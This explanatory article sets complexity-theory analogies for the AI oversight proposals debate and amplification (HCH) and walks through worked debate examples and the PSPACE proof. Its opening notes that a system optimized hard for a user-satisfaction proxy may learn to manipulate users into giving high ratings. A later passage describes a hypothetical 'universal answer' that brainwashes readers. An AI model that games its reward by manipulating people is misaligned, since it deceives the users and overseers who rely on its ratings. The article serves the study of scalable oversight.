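# Complexity-class analogies for debate and amplification

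## What do complexity classes have to do with supervising an AI?

Debate and amplification are two proposals for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. To estimate what such training could achieve in principle, they used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In their analogy, they replaced the human with a fast but limited algorithm and asked which problems a much stronger machine could learn to solve with feedback from that algorithm alone.

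Both proposals address a problem of supervision. A machine-learning system needs a training signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that the rules of Go provide this signal automatically, and that a person can provide it for labelling images or driving well. But a single person cannot manage the security of a large computer network, or judge an AI system's plan for doing so by looking at it. Some such tasks eventually produce results that can serve as feedback, such as economic growth over several years, but this feedback is very slow. Developers therefore tend to use a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that is optimized hard enough for the proxy may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

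In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) consider the same boundary for a human supervisor. A person can show a robotic gripper how to pick up a block, and the system can learn by imitation. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can recognise a backflip. On harder tasks, the person can neither do the task nor judge the answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be wrong in ways the person cannot see, and something would then have to point out those errors too. This regress has a close counterpart in complexity theory.

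Mathematics now has real examples of answers that people cannot readily judge. After OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so that check could take the place of human judgment, but a network security plan comes with no such check.

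### Questions, sizes and growth

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions. For example, the decision problem "given a whole number, is it prime?" includes the question "Is 91 prime?" The size of a question, usually written n, is the length of the text needed to write it down, so a number's size is how many digits it has, not its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method that has to count up to its input is therefore impractical even for inputs this short.

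Theorists care about how running time grows with the input size, n. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 2.5 millionths of a second at size 50 and 10 millionths at size 100. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100. Growth with a fixed exponent, like n² or n³, is called polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. By convention, theorists count polynomial time as feasible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson concedes that an exponential-time algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat a polynomial-time one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The convention survives because such cases seldom arise, and because a polynomial-time algorithm that delegates work to another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall.

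### From sorting to board games

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. For example, someone can sort n exam papers by repeatedly pulling out the lowest remaining mark, which takes roughly n²/2 comparisons, or about 5,000 for a hundred papers. They can then answer yes-or-no questions about the order, such as whether a given candidate came in the top ten.

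Now take a map of towns and roads, and ask whether there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. Mathematicians call such a trip a Hamiltonian cycle. With 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion possible orders to try, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves the problem in polynomial time on every map. Checking a proposed trip is much easier, since one only has to tick off the towns and make sure that each leg follows a road. The trip is a witness: a short piece of evidence for the answer "yes" that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have witnesses. In symbols, if q is the question, x the proposed witness and H the checking algorithm, the answer is yes exactly when

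∃x H(q, x) = 1

where ∃ reads "there exists" and the output 1 means that H accepts. The definition is lopsided. If a map has no round trip, nobody knows of any short witness that would always prove it.

One can also read the formula as a game with a single move, which the player wins by naming an x that H accepts. Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ reads "for all". This formula is true if the first player has a move x that wins, according to H, whatever reply y the opponent makes. Suppose a coffee chain must choose which of n sites to open, a rival will then pick from the sites left over, and a simple formula gives the sales of each chain. Can the first chain choose sites that keep it ahead whatever the rival does? Showing a checker the winning choice does not obviously settle the question, because the checker may still have to consider exponentially many replies. In ordinary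 chess the same question is easy, because there are only a few dozen legal replies. It becomes hard when the number of possible moves is exponential, as it is when each move is a paragraph of text.

Problems of this two-move form make up the class Σ2. Each further alternation of "there exists" and "for all" gives another level, Σ3, Σ4 and so on. P is Σ0 and NP is Σ1. Together, the levels form the polynomial hierarchy.

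At any one level, the number of moves stays fixed, however long the question. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas capture PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The standard example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, such as Go on an n-by-n board where play must stop after n² moves. A computer can find out by playing through every possible game. This takes exponential time but little memory, because the computer stores only the current line of play and a note of what it has already tried at each move, and it can reuse that space whenever it backs up. Irving and colleagues list other problems in PSPACE, including counting an exponentially large collection of objects when each object is easy to check, and simulating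 a physical process for exponentially many steps when its state stays small.

### Beyond PSPACE, and oracles

EXP allows exponential time. Chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of the game is in EXP, because a game can pass through exponentially many positions. NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. Each "yes" answer has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is whether a given set of n patterned tiles can cover a square floor 2ⁿ tiles wide with every edge matching, where the witness is the finished floor. R contains every problem that some always-halting algorithm solves, however long it takes. A few famous problems are outside R, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop.

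An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query but whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and each query counts as one step. Suppose an oracle answers whether a road map contains a Hamiltonian cycle, and it has answered yes for some map. An algorithm can then find the cycle by deleting a road, querying the oracle on the remaining map, putting the road back if the answer is no, and moving on to the next road. After one query per road, only the cycle is left. The oracle has let a weak algorithm find something that it had no known way of finding quickly alone. A person who consults an AI system is in a similar position, except that an oracle is right by definition.

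### The two training proposals

In debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one wins only if the other loses. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The agent proposing Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through has admitted defeat. If the question comes with more material than a judge could read, the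 agents can reveal small parts of it as they argue. After training, users can skip the argument and take the opening answer, because the threat of losing the debate has already shaped what the agents say first.

Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, uses a human expert, H, and a model, X, with no opponent. H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the replies. X then trains to imitate the combined answers, which gives H better assistants for the next round. At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone and X learns only what H can answer unaided. H can then leave those easier questions to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. To save the expert's time, another model learns to predict how H splits questions and combines replies.

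One of their test tasks illustrates the idea by asking for the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star may be 0 or 1. Sixteen inputs match, but H doesn't have to look at them all. It can set the first star to 0 and then to 1, ask X for each of the two smaller sums, and add the results. A hand-coded algorithm played the part of H in the experiments, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't test whether people can split up interesting real questions in this way. The idealised limit of the process is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a human who can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can do the same without end.

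Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE if the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas judging answers directly reaches only NP. They called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect tractable machine-learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE.

### Which gaps are theorems

How much the step from NP to PSPACE is worth depends on whether the classes really differ. The known order is

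P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R

where ⊆ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. Every one of these inclusions is a theorem, and the proofs are mostly short. A problem in P is in NP because the checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. A machine with polynomial memory can try all the moves one after another, which puts the whole hierarchy inside PSPACE. And PSPACE fits inside EXP because a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible states, and a machine that returns to an earlier state is in a loop and will never halt.

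Theorists have proved far fewer of the gaps. They know that P is smaller than EXP, NP is smaller than NEXP, and NEXP is smaller than R. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody has proved which. NP and PSPACE could still be the same class, in which case debate would have no advantage over direct judging on this scale. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule that out, because NP could still equal PSPACE.

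Nearly everyone expects NP and PSPACE to differ. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) describes P ≠ PSPACE, a weaker statement than NP ≠ PSPACE, as widely believed, but reports "scant progress" on separating time from memory. The paper's theorem implies that the hardest problems solvable in linear memory need at least roughly quadratic time. Proving P ≠ PSPACE would also require ruling out n³, n⁴ and every other polynomial.

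Belief in conjectures such as P ≠ NP rests largely on experience. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity, cites the many failed attempts to find fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP, and adds that a fast algorithm for just one of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Neither point proves that P ≠ NP, and there is a known obstacle to finding a proof. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has the same oracle. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so no technique that relativises can settle the question, as the same blog's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) notes.

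Conjectures about hardness sometimes fail. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. The new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains a viable conjecture. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, a relative of the Hamiltonian cycle, which take roughly 2ⁿ time. Specialists now disagree mainly about when a proof of P ≠ NP will arrive. After AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time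 that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is just as sure that the classes differ but does not expect to live to see it proved "by man or machine".

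## What did the early blog posts say about how far weak supervision could reach?

Between 2014 and 2017 Paul Christiano, a co-author of both 2018 papers, worked through many of the ideas behind them in blog posts. In one early design, an AI system takes whichever action it expects its human overseer to rate most highly. An action must look good to both the system and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. To get around this limit, Christiano proposed letting the overseer consult the system before giving a rating. With enough time and help, a weak overseer can judge a system slightly smarter than itself, and that system can then help to judge a slightly smarter one. In December 2014 he suggested that this could continue until the system was limited by the available technology rather than the overseer.

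He had no theorem to support this. Over the next few years he proposed definitions of what a person aided by copies could do, and gave examples of tasks that seemed within or beyond that person's reach.

### Any computation that fits in a gigabyte

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, a forerunner of HCH, makes some of the boldest claims. He imagines a function, J, that returns his considered judgment on any question. To define it, he supposes that he has a few days to answer a question, with all his normal tools, and that he can ask J any other question and get an immediate reply. R[J] stands for the answers he would give with this help. J is his considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that his answers after consulting J are the ones J already gives. Each question and answer is a file of at most one gigabyte.

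Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some chess position. Christiano would ask J, for each of White's legal moves, whether White can force a win from the resulting position with Black to play. If J says yes for any move, his answer is yes. J's replies come from the same procedure, one move further on, until the questions reach checkmates that anyone can recognise. The answers for all the earlier positions are then correct, although nobody has looked more than one move ahead.

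He makes a similar argument about long computations. For any computation that uses at most a gigabyte of memory, he could carry out one step and then ask J for the result of the rest. The chain of questions can be very long, because a gigabyte is eight billion bits, with 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. PSPACE also limits memory but not time, though its limit grows with the length of the question. A fixed gigabyte allows only finitely many questions, and complexity theory counts any finite set of questions as easy, since an algorithm could store all the answers in a table.

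Christiano expected the method to work on messier questions too, and thought it could produce a physical theory as good as today's. But it couldn't supply missing facts. For example, someone who doesn't know exactly how much Mars weighs can't work it out by consulting copies of themselves, unless one of them can collect the evidence within a few days.

The method also depends on who is being copied. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment would still play terrible chess, and their views on political economy would be no better than their first reaction. Christiano thought there was "a good chance" that an adult with a few days to think is past some threshold of universality, partly because adults know to ask how they should approach a question. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, supports this with a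 calculation. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes a person a hundred times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years of work, which copies could supply. But this assumes that being less able only makes a person slower, which a sceptic about universality would dispute.

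### The 2016 definition and its buildable variants

Christiano named HCH in January 2016, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he reposted in 2018. In HCH, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. This produces an endless chain of copies. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition available of "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

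Since nobody can imitate a person perfectly, he also defined three versions that someone could build:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, P. Its output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learner, A, which learns by trial and error to earn high scores. It looks for the output that a human will rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ.
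- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market, whose participants predict what a human will say after consulting the same market.

Developers can train HCHᴾ by giving a real person the current, imperfect version of the machine and recording the person's answers. HCHᴾ differs from P's best guess at the ideal HCH's answers. That guess would generally be more accurate, but developers could not train it, because nobody can run HCH to get its answers.

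By definition, none of the three can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that the reinforcement learner probably would be and the other two probably wouldn't. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, he instead calls the predictor and the market "much dicier". He doesn't explain the ranking, but it fits the earlier backflip example, since a system that seeks a high rating can produce things the person couldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a human who is more guarded about accepting what the machine offers makes the whole system less capable but more likely to keep serving the human's interests.

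*Predicting HCH using expert advice* uses a small example to show that a good predictor of one person can be a poor predictor of a large group of copies. Suppose a person would answer 0 to one question and 1 to another, and an AI system doesn't know which answer goes with which question. It can sensibly give 0 and 1 equal odds on each question. The person's two answers always add up to 1, but if the system draws each answer separately, the total is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. A tree with billions of questions has far more of these connections to get wrong. Christiano was pessimistic about predicting HCH itself for this reason, but he still expected a tree of slightly inconsistent copies to be useful.

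### Weak and strong HCH

In the 2016 definition, Hugh can only send questions and read answers, so every message has to be short enough for one person to handle. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up tasks, gives an example in which each worker has 15 minutes. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask copies for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then ask another copy to add up the pieces. But nobody can sort a list of a million items this way, because the list is too long to give to the first worker.

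Pointers remove this obstacle. A pointer is a short label that stands for a text without displaying it. A worker might receive the instruction "sort list #1", open only the first few items, and pass the label on to other copies of the worker. Similarly, a group can summarise a book that none of its members has read in full.

Christiano introduced strong HCH as an extension of the original, which people now call weak HCH. In strong HCH, a human can resume a conversation with a copy they have already consulted, and messages can include pointers to other copies. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* instead describes strong HCH as letting the copies talk to one another directly and read and write to a shared external memory. Zhu remarks that they could therefore implement arbitrary Turing machines and escape any limits that the structure of weak HCH imposes. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer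 that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any algorithm. Ought explains how people could run one, with each worker performing a single step and seeing only the current symbol and pointers to the stretches of tape on either side.

The remark about Turing machines concerns what copies could compute with unlimited steps and memory. It doesn't indicate how many copies a task would need or how weak HCH compares on the same scale. Zhu reasons by analogy that weak HCH can emulate one person thinking for a long time, therefore a team, therefore teams of teams, up to the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the United States. Zhu thought that weak HCH would still struggle to design a rocket if the person being copied knew no calculus. Strong HCH might manage, with the knowledge held in the shared memory and the humans working like ants in a colony, though Zhu admitted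 confusion about the details. Later proofs replaced these comparisons with complexity classes, EXP for weak HCH and R for strong HCH, as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* reports.

Readers often confused the two versions. According to Zhu, most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. Another commentator believed that almost everyone meant the strong one. That commentator had also said that the versions differed in branching, with each human in weak HCH consulting only one further copy. A reader asked how such a chain could answer "Should I get laser eye surgery?", which naturally splits into several questions. The commentator then reread the original posts and withdrew the explanation, because humans in both versions can consult many copies.

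One objection to strong HCH was that if a human can keep returning to the same copy, and that copy is a trained model already more capable than the human, the human may as well give it the whole problem. The human would then no longer split the task into small pieces that people can follow, and this splitting was a large part of the scheme's appeal as a safe way to gain capability.

### Obstructions

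Christiano's *Capability amplification*, from October 2016, is the most systematic of the early posts about limits. A policy is a rule for what a system does in response to what it observes. Capability amplification means using a policy A many times, with much more computation, to implement a better policy, A⁺. For example, suppose a question-answering system doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds can ask it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble.

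Christiano then asks which policies one can reach by repeating this. C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. Ideally, every policy that developers could implement efficiently would be reachable from a trivial policy that does nothing. An obstruction divides the policies into a lower group and an upper group that no chain can connect, because amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as a member of the upper group.

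Christiano proves that one such barrier exists in a toy model. Suppose his brain contains a random function, f, which takes a string of zeros and ones and returns a single 0 or 1. The only way to find a value of f is to read him the string, one digit per second. If a round of amplification can last one day, or 86,400 seconds, he can evaluate strings of up to 86,400 digits. An oracle for f on strings of that length or shorter can stand in for Christiano during the day, so amplifying any policy that can be implemented with this oracle gives another such policy. No number of rounds will produce the value of f on a string of 86,401 digits.

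Complexity theorists often reason with oracles in this way, and Christiano also uses other terms from the field. He calls the amplified computations "exponentially expensive" and notes that the policy they approach after endless rounds, which is very similar to HCH, is uncomputable. But he names no complexity classes, and he orders policies by how happy people would be with them rather than by the time or memory a problem requires.

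Whether the barrier matters depends on what f contains. If f is only noise, nothing of value is out of reach. If f encodes details of human values, Christiano thought a system without them could still avoid obvious disasters and stay under human control. The worst case is that f encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system that had learned f could outcompete the amplified one.

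Christiano also gives a harder example that he can't settle. Copies of someone who has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy lasts one day. A single copy probably can't learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies who each lack it. In 2016 he wrote only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

### Depth, loops and the person being copied

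Readers of the 2018 repost asked Christiano how large the tree of copies would have to be. One asked what it could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

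Another reader asked how the process could finish. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. The questions have to get smaller in some definite sense, but the definition of HCH doesn't require this, and it also allows questions to depend on each other in a circle. If A depends on B and B depends on A, more than one set of answers may be consistent. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes each person who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano accepted that HCH has no unique definition in such cases, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. He had raised a similar worry in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where a theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies J = R[J], but not that it is a good one.

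Christiano's two definitions of a reachable policy may also not be equivalent. A reader of *Capability amplification* pointed out that some pairs of policies may not be comparable, for example if one is better at law and the other at chemistry. One policy can then be "no better than" another without the other being at least as good. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that there were "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. He thought Christiano's replies would resolve one difficulty while making others worse, and he could see no single way of setting all the variables that made the scheme work.

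The human is the hardest variable to specify. Christiano's arguments rely on a person who is reasonable, intelligent and cooperative, and *Epistemology of HCH* argues that formally defining those qualities may be as hard as defining human values. Proving what HCH can compute requires replacing the person with a Turing machine or an oracle, and the essay suggests that the result is really "OCO" (Oracles Consulting OCO).

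## Why can a judge settle harder questions by watching a debate than by checking one answer?

Irving and colleagues call the polynomial-time judge H. It outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and the AI systems it supervises have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues consider several ways of using H. In each successive one, H receives one more statement from an AI system before giving its verdict.

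### Labels and witnesses

With no statements, H answers the questions itself and a model learns to reproduce its answers, which is supervised learning. A powerful enough model can fit any such H, but it only learns to give H's answers, so it can settle only questions in P. A model that copies a human may do slightly better than the human because it can average out random slips, but it won't correct a mistake that the human makes every time.

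With one statement, the model proposes an answer x and H checks it. This corresponds to reinforcement learning with H's approval as the reward, and it lets H supervise work H couldn't do itself. In Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But H can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. If such a group exists, a model with unlimited computing power will find it. So together the model and H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x) = 1, which are the questions in NP.

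Because NP guarantees witnesses only for "yes" answers, H can't confirm a "no" this way. If there is no group of 300 mutual friends, H sees only failed proposals, which could mean that no group exists or that the model is bad at searching. Someone who is sure that the model searches perfectly can take its failure as a "no", but H hasn't checked that answer. Questions whose "no" answers have short witnesses form the class coNP, which most theorists expect to differ from NP.

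### Adding an opponent

A second AI system can supply the missing check. Suppose Alice claims that the network contains no group of 300 mutual friends. Bob can refute her by naming one. If Bob searches perfectly and finds none, Alice is right.

Two statements can also settle questions that combine both kinds of claim. Suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 300 people. Alice has to name a group of 300, and Bob then has to name a bigger one. H can check both groups. The answer is yes exactly when

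∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where x is Alice's group, y is Bob's, and H outputs 1 if Alice's group is genuine and Bob's is not. Irving and colleagues make the same point about holidays. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob will beat any other opening answer by naming somewhere better.

The order of statements in a debate matters because each reply can depend on everything said before it. *PSPACE-Complete Problems*, a set of teaching notes, compares two formulas that both require x and y, each either 0 or 1, to differ. The formula with ∀x ∃y is true because whoever picks y can look at x and choose the opposite. The formula with ∃y ∀x is false because y is picked first, and whoever picks x can match it. For the same reason, two turns of a debate can't generally be merged into one.

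We can also picture these games as trees. Thorstensen's lecture slides, *PSPACE-completeness*, describe P as a tree without branches. An NP question is a tree that needs only one good branch for a "yes", while a coNP question is a tree that needs every branch to be good. A longer game alternates between the two requirements, because Alice needs one good option at each of her turns and has to survive all of Bob's options at each of his.

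Irving and colleagues continue the series to any number of statements:

| Number of statements | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P = Σ0 | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP = Σ1 | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2 | Games with two moves |
| n, the same for every question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | Σn | Games with n moves |
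| Polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of moves |

H is a polynomial-time algorithm in every row, so the extra reach comes entirely from the statements it hears before it decides.

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a long debate can work. A polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers with up to n bits, and a list of the primes among them would be far too long for H to read.

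In the debate, Alice states how many primes are in the range and how many are in each half. Bob picks a half whose count he says is false. Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left. H tests whether that number is prime.

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. One way the debate could go is this:

| Round | Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
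|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 8 to 11, 1 in 12 to 15 | 8 to 11 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 9, 1 in 10 to 11 | 8 to 9 |
| 4 | 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 9 is prime. H finds that it isn't, and Bob wins.

Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped Alice, because two correct counts can't add up to an incorrect total. If her total is false, either her two counts don't add up to it, which H can check with one addition, or at least one of them is false and Bob can challenge it. By challenging a false count after each split, Bob can narrow the error down to a single number. If Alice instead says six and splits the total truthfully, every count Bob can challenge is correct, including her claim about the last number. Her best strategy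 is therefore to give the right answer at the start.

In this debate, H does four additions and one primality test. For numbers of up to 40 bits, the debate takes 40 rounds, whereas a person testing all of the roughly 10¹² candidates at one per second would need about 35,000 years.

This comparison makes the alternative look worse than it is, because mathematicians can count primes without testing every number. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power of n/2 steps. For 40 bits that is about a million steps, which a computer can easily manage, but the number still grows exponentially. At 400 bits, the algorithm needs about 10⁶⁰ steps, while the debate needs 400 rounds.

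The debate saves work only for H. Alice still has to know the correct counts, and the theorem assumes she has unlimited time to find them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols meant to reduce this work, in which an honest debater can win within a time limit.

### How hard is counting?

The same method works for any collection whose members H can check one at a time, such as all the groups of 300 mutual friends in a network. Theorists call this class of counting problems #P, pronounced "sharp P". Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Toda's theorem that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P. So an algorithm with an oracle for counting could settle any question that a debate with a fixed number of statements can settle. If some fixed number of statements were enough for every counting problem, the hierarchy would stop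 growing at a fixed level, which few theorists expect. Counting in general therefore probably needs debates that get longer as the questions get longer.

Irving and colleagues write that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this. The two classes aren't directly comparable, because #P contains problems whose answers are numbers and PSPACE contains yes-or-no questions. The usual comparison is between PSPACE and the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a counting oracle, all of which are in PSPACE. If P were equal to PSPACE, the algorithm could solve every problem in PSPACE without the oracle. A proof that some PSPACE problems can't be solved with the oracle would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which is still unproven. This doesn't affect the prime-counting debate, which only requires counting to be possible within PSPACE.

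No one has proved that H can't do the counting alone, either. In November 2026, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP showed that computing the permanent of a table of numbers, one of the hardest problems in #P, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, because ordinary algorithms can also do other things, such as inspect the individual digits of a number. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that it is still unknown whether algorithms can compute #P functions in polynomial time.

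### Checking a long computation at a single step

Splitting a range in half also works for a process with many steps. Suppose a process starts with the number 7, and each step triples the number and keeps only the last two digits. The first eight steps give 21, 63, 89, 67, 1, 3, 9 and 27. Alice claims the number after eight steps is 54.

Alice must name the number at the halfway point, after four steps. She says 67, which is correct, so Bob challenges the second half. She then says that the number after six steps is 6. The process leads from 6 to 18 to 54, so Bob challenges the stretch from step four to step six. Alice says the number after step five is 2, and Bob challenges the single step from 67 to 2. H triples 67, gets 201, and rules for Bob because the last two digits are 01, not 02. H would have found no error if it had checked only the last two steps.

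Eight steps take three rounds, and a trillion steps take 40. The method needs a state small enough for Alice to write out and a rule that H can apply in polynomial time. It also needs deterministic steps, because if the steps were random, Alice could combine individually plausible outcomes to reach a very unlikely result.

Theorem 1 of the debate paper extends this idea to every problem in PSPACE. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves L. H depends on L, but the same H works for every question in L.

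### The proof of Theorem 1

Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two sentences, because a standard textbook result does most of the work. The textbook result concerns quantified Boolean formulas. A formula of this kind has a series of "there exists" and "for all" choices, each of which sets a variable to 0 or 1, followed by an ordinary logical formula. Bun (2023), in *Savitch’s Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, gives this example:

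∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ z

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and 1 counts as true. Alice chooses x and z and wants the last part to come out true. Bob chooses y and wants it to come out false. Alice can win by setting x to 1 and then, whatever Bob does, setting z to 1, so the whole formula is true. Bun also asks students about

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂)

This one is false, because Bob can set both of his variables to 0.

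Every quantified Boolean formula is a debate in which Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables. H puts their choices into the formula and checks whether it is true, which takes polynomial time. If one player has two choices in a row, the other can make a dummy statement in between that H ignores. Theorem 1 therefore follows if H can translate any question in PSPACE into a quantified Boolean formula of polynomial length that is true exactly when the answer is yes.

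Suppose a machine solves L with a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot of the machine records the contents of its memory and its current place in its program. Each snapshot takes m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the question, so there are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots. If the machine repeats a snapshot, it loops forever, so any "yes" must come within 2ᵐ steps. Suppose also that the machine clears its memory before it finishes, so that only one snapshot means "yes".

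Let Ψᵢ(A, B) be the claim that the machine gets from snapshot A to snapshot B in at most 2ⁱ steps. The answer to the question is yes exactly when Ψₘ(start, yes) is true.

The simplest claim, Ψ₀(A, B), is true if A and B are the same or if B comes one step after A. H can check this directly. For a longer stretch, the machine gets from A to B in time if there is some midpoint, C, that splits the journey into two halves that are each short enough:

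Ψᵢ(A, B) = ∃C [Ψᵢ₋₁(A, C) ∧ Ψᵢ₋₁(C, B)]

This is correct, but it makes the formula too long for H to write down. Each level contains two copies of the level below, so if m is 1,000, the full formula contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ copies of the one-step check.

Rao (2018), in *TQBF*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this version makes no use of "for all" choices. With one of these, Bob can choose which half to check, and the formula needs only one copy of the level below:

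Ψᵢ(A, B) = ∃C ∀(X, Y) ∈ {(A, C), (C, B)} Ψᵢ₋₁(X, Y)

The part in curly brackets lists the two halves of the journey, and X and Y are the ends of whichever half Bob picks. If Bob names a pair that isn't one of the two halves, H rules for Alice. Each level now adds only a few snapshots' worth of text, an amount proportional to m, and there are m levels, so the total length is proportional to m². H can build the formula from the question in polynomial time and then move all the choices to the front.

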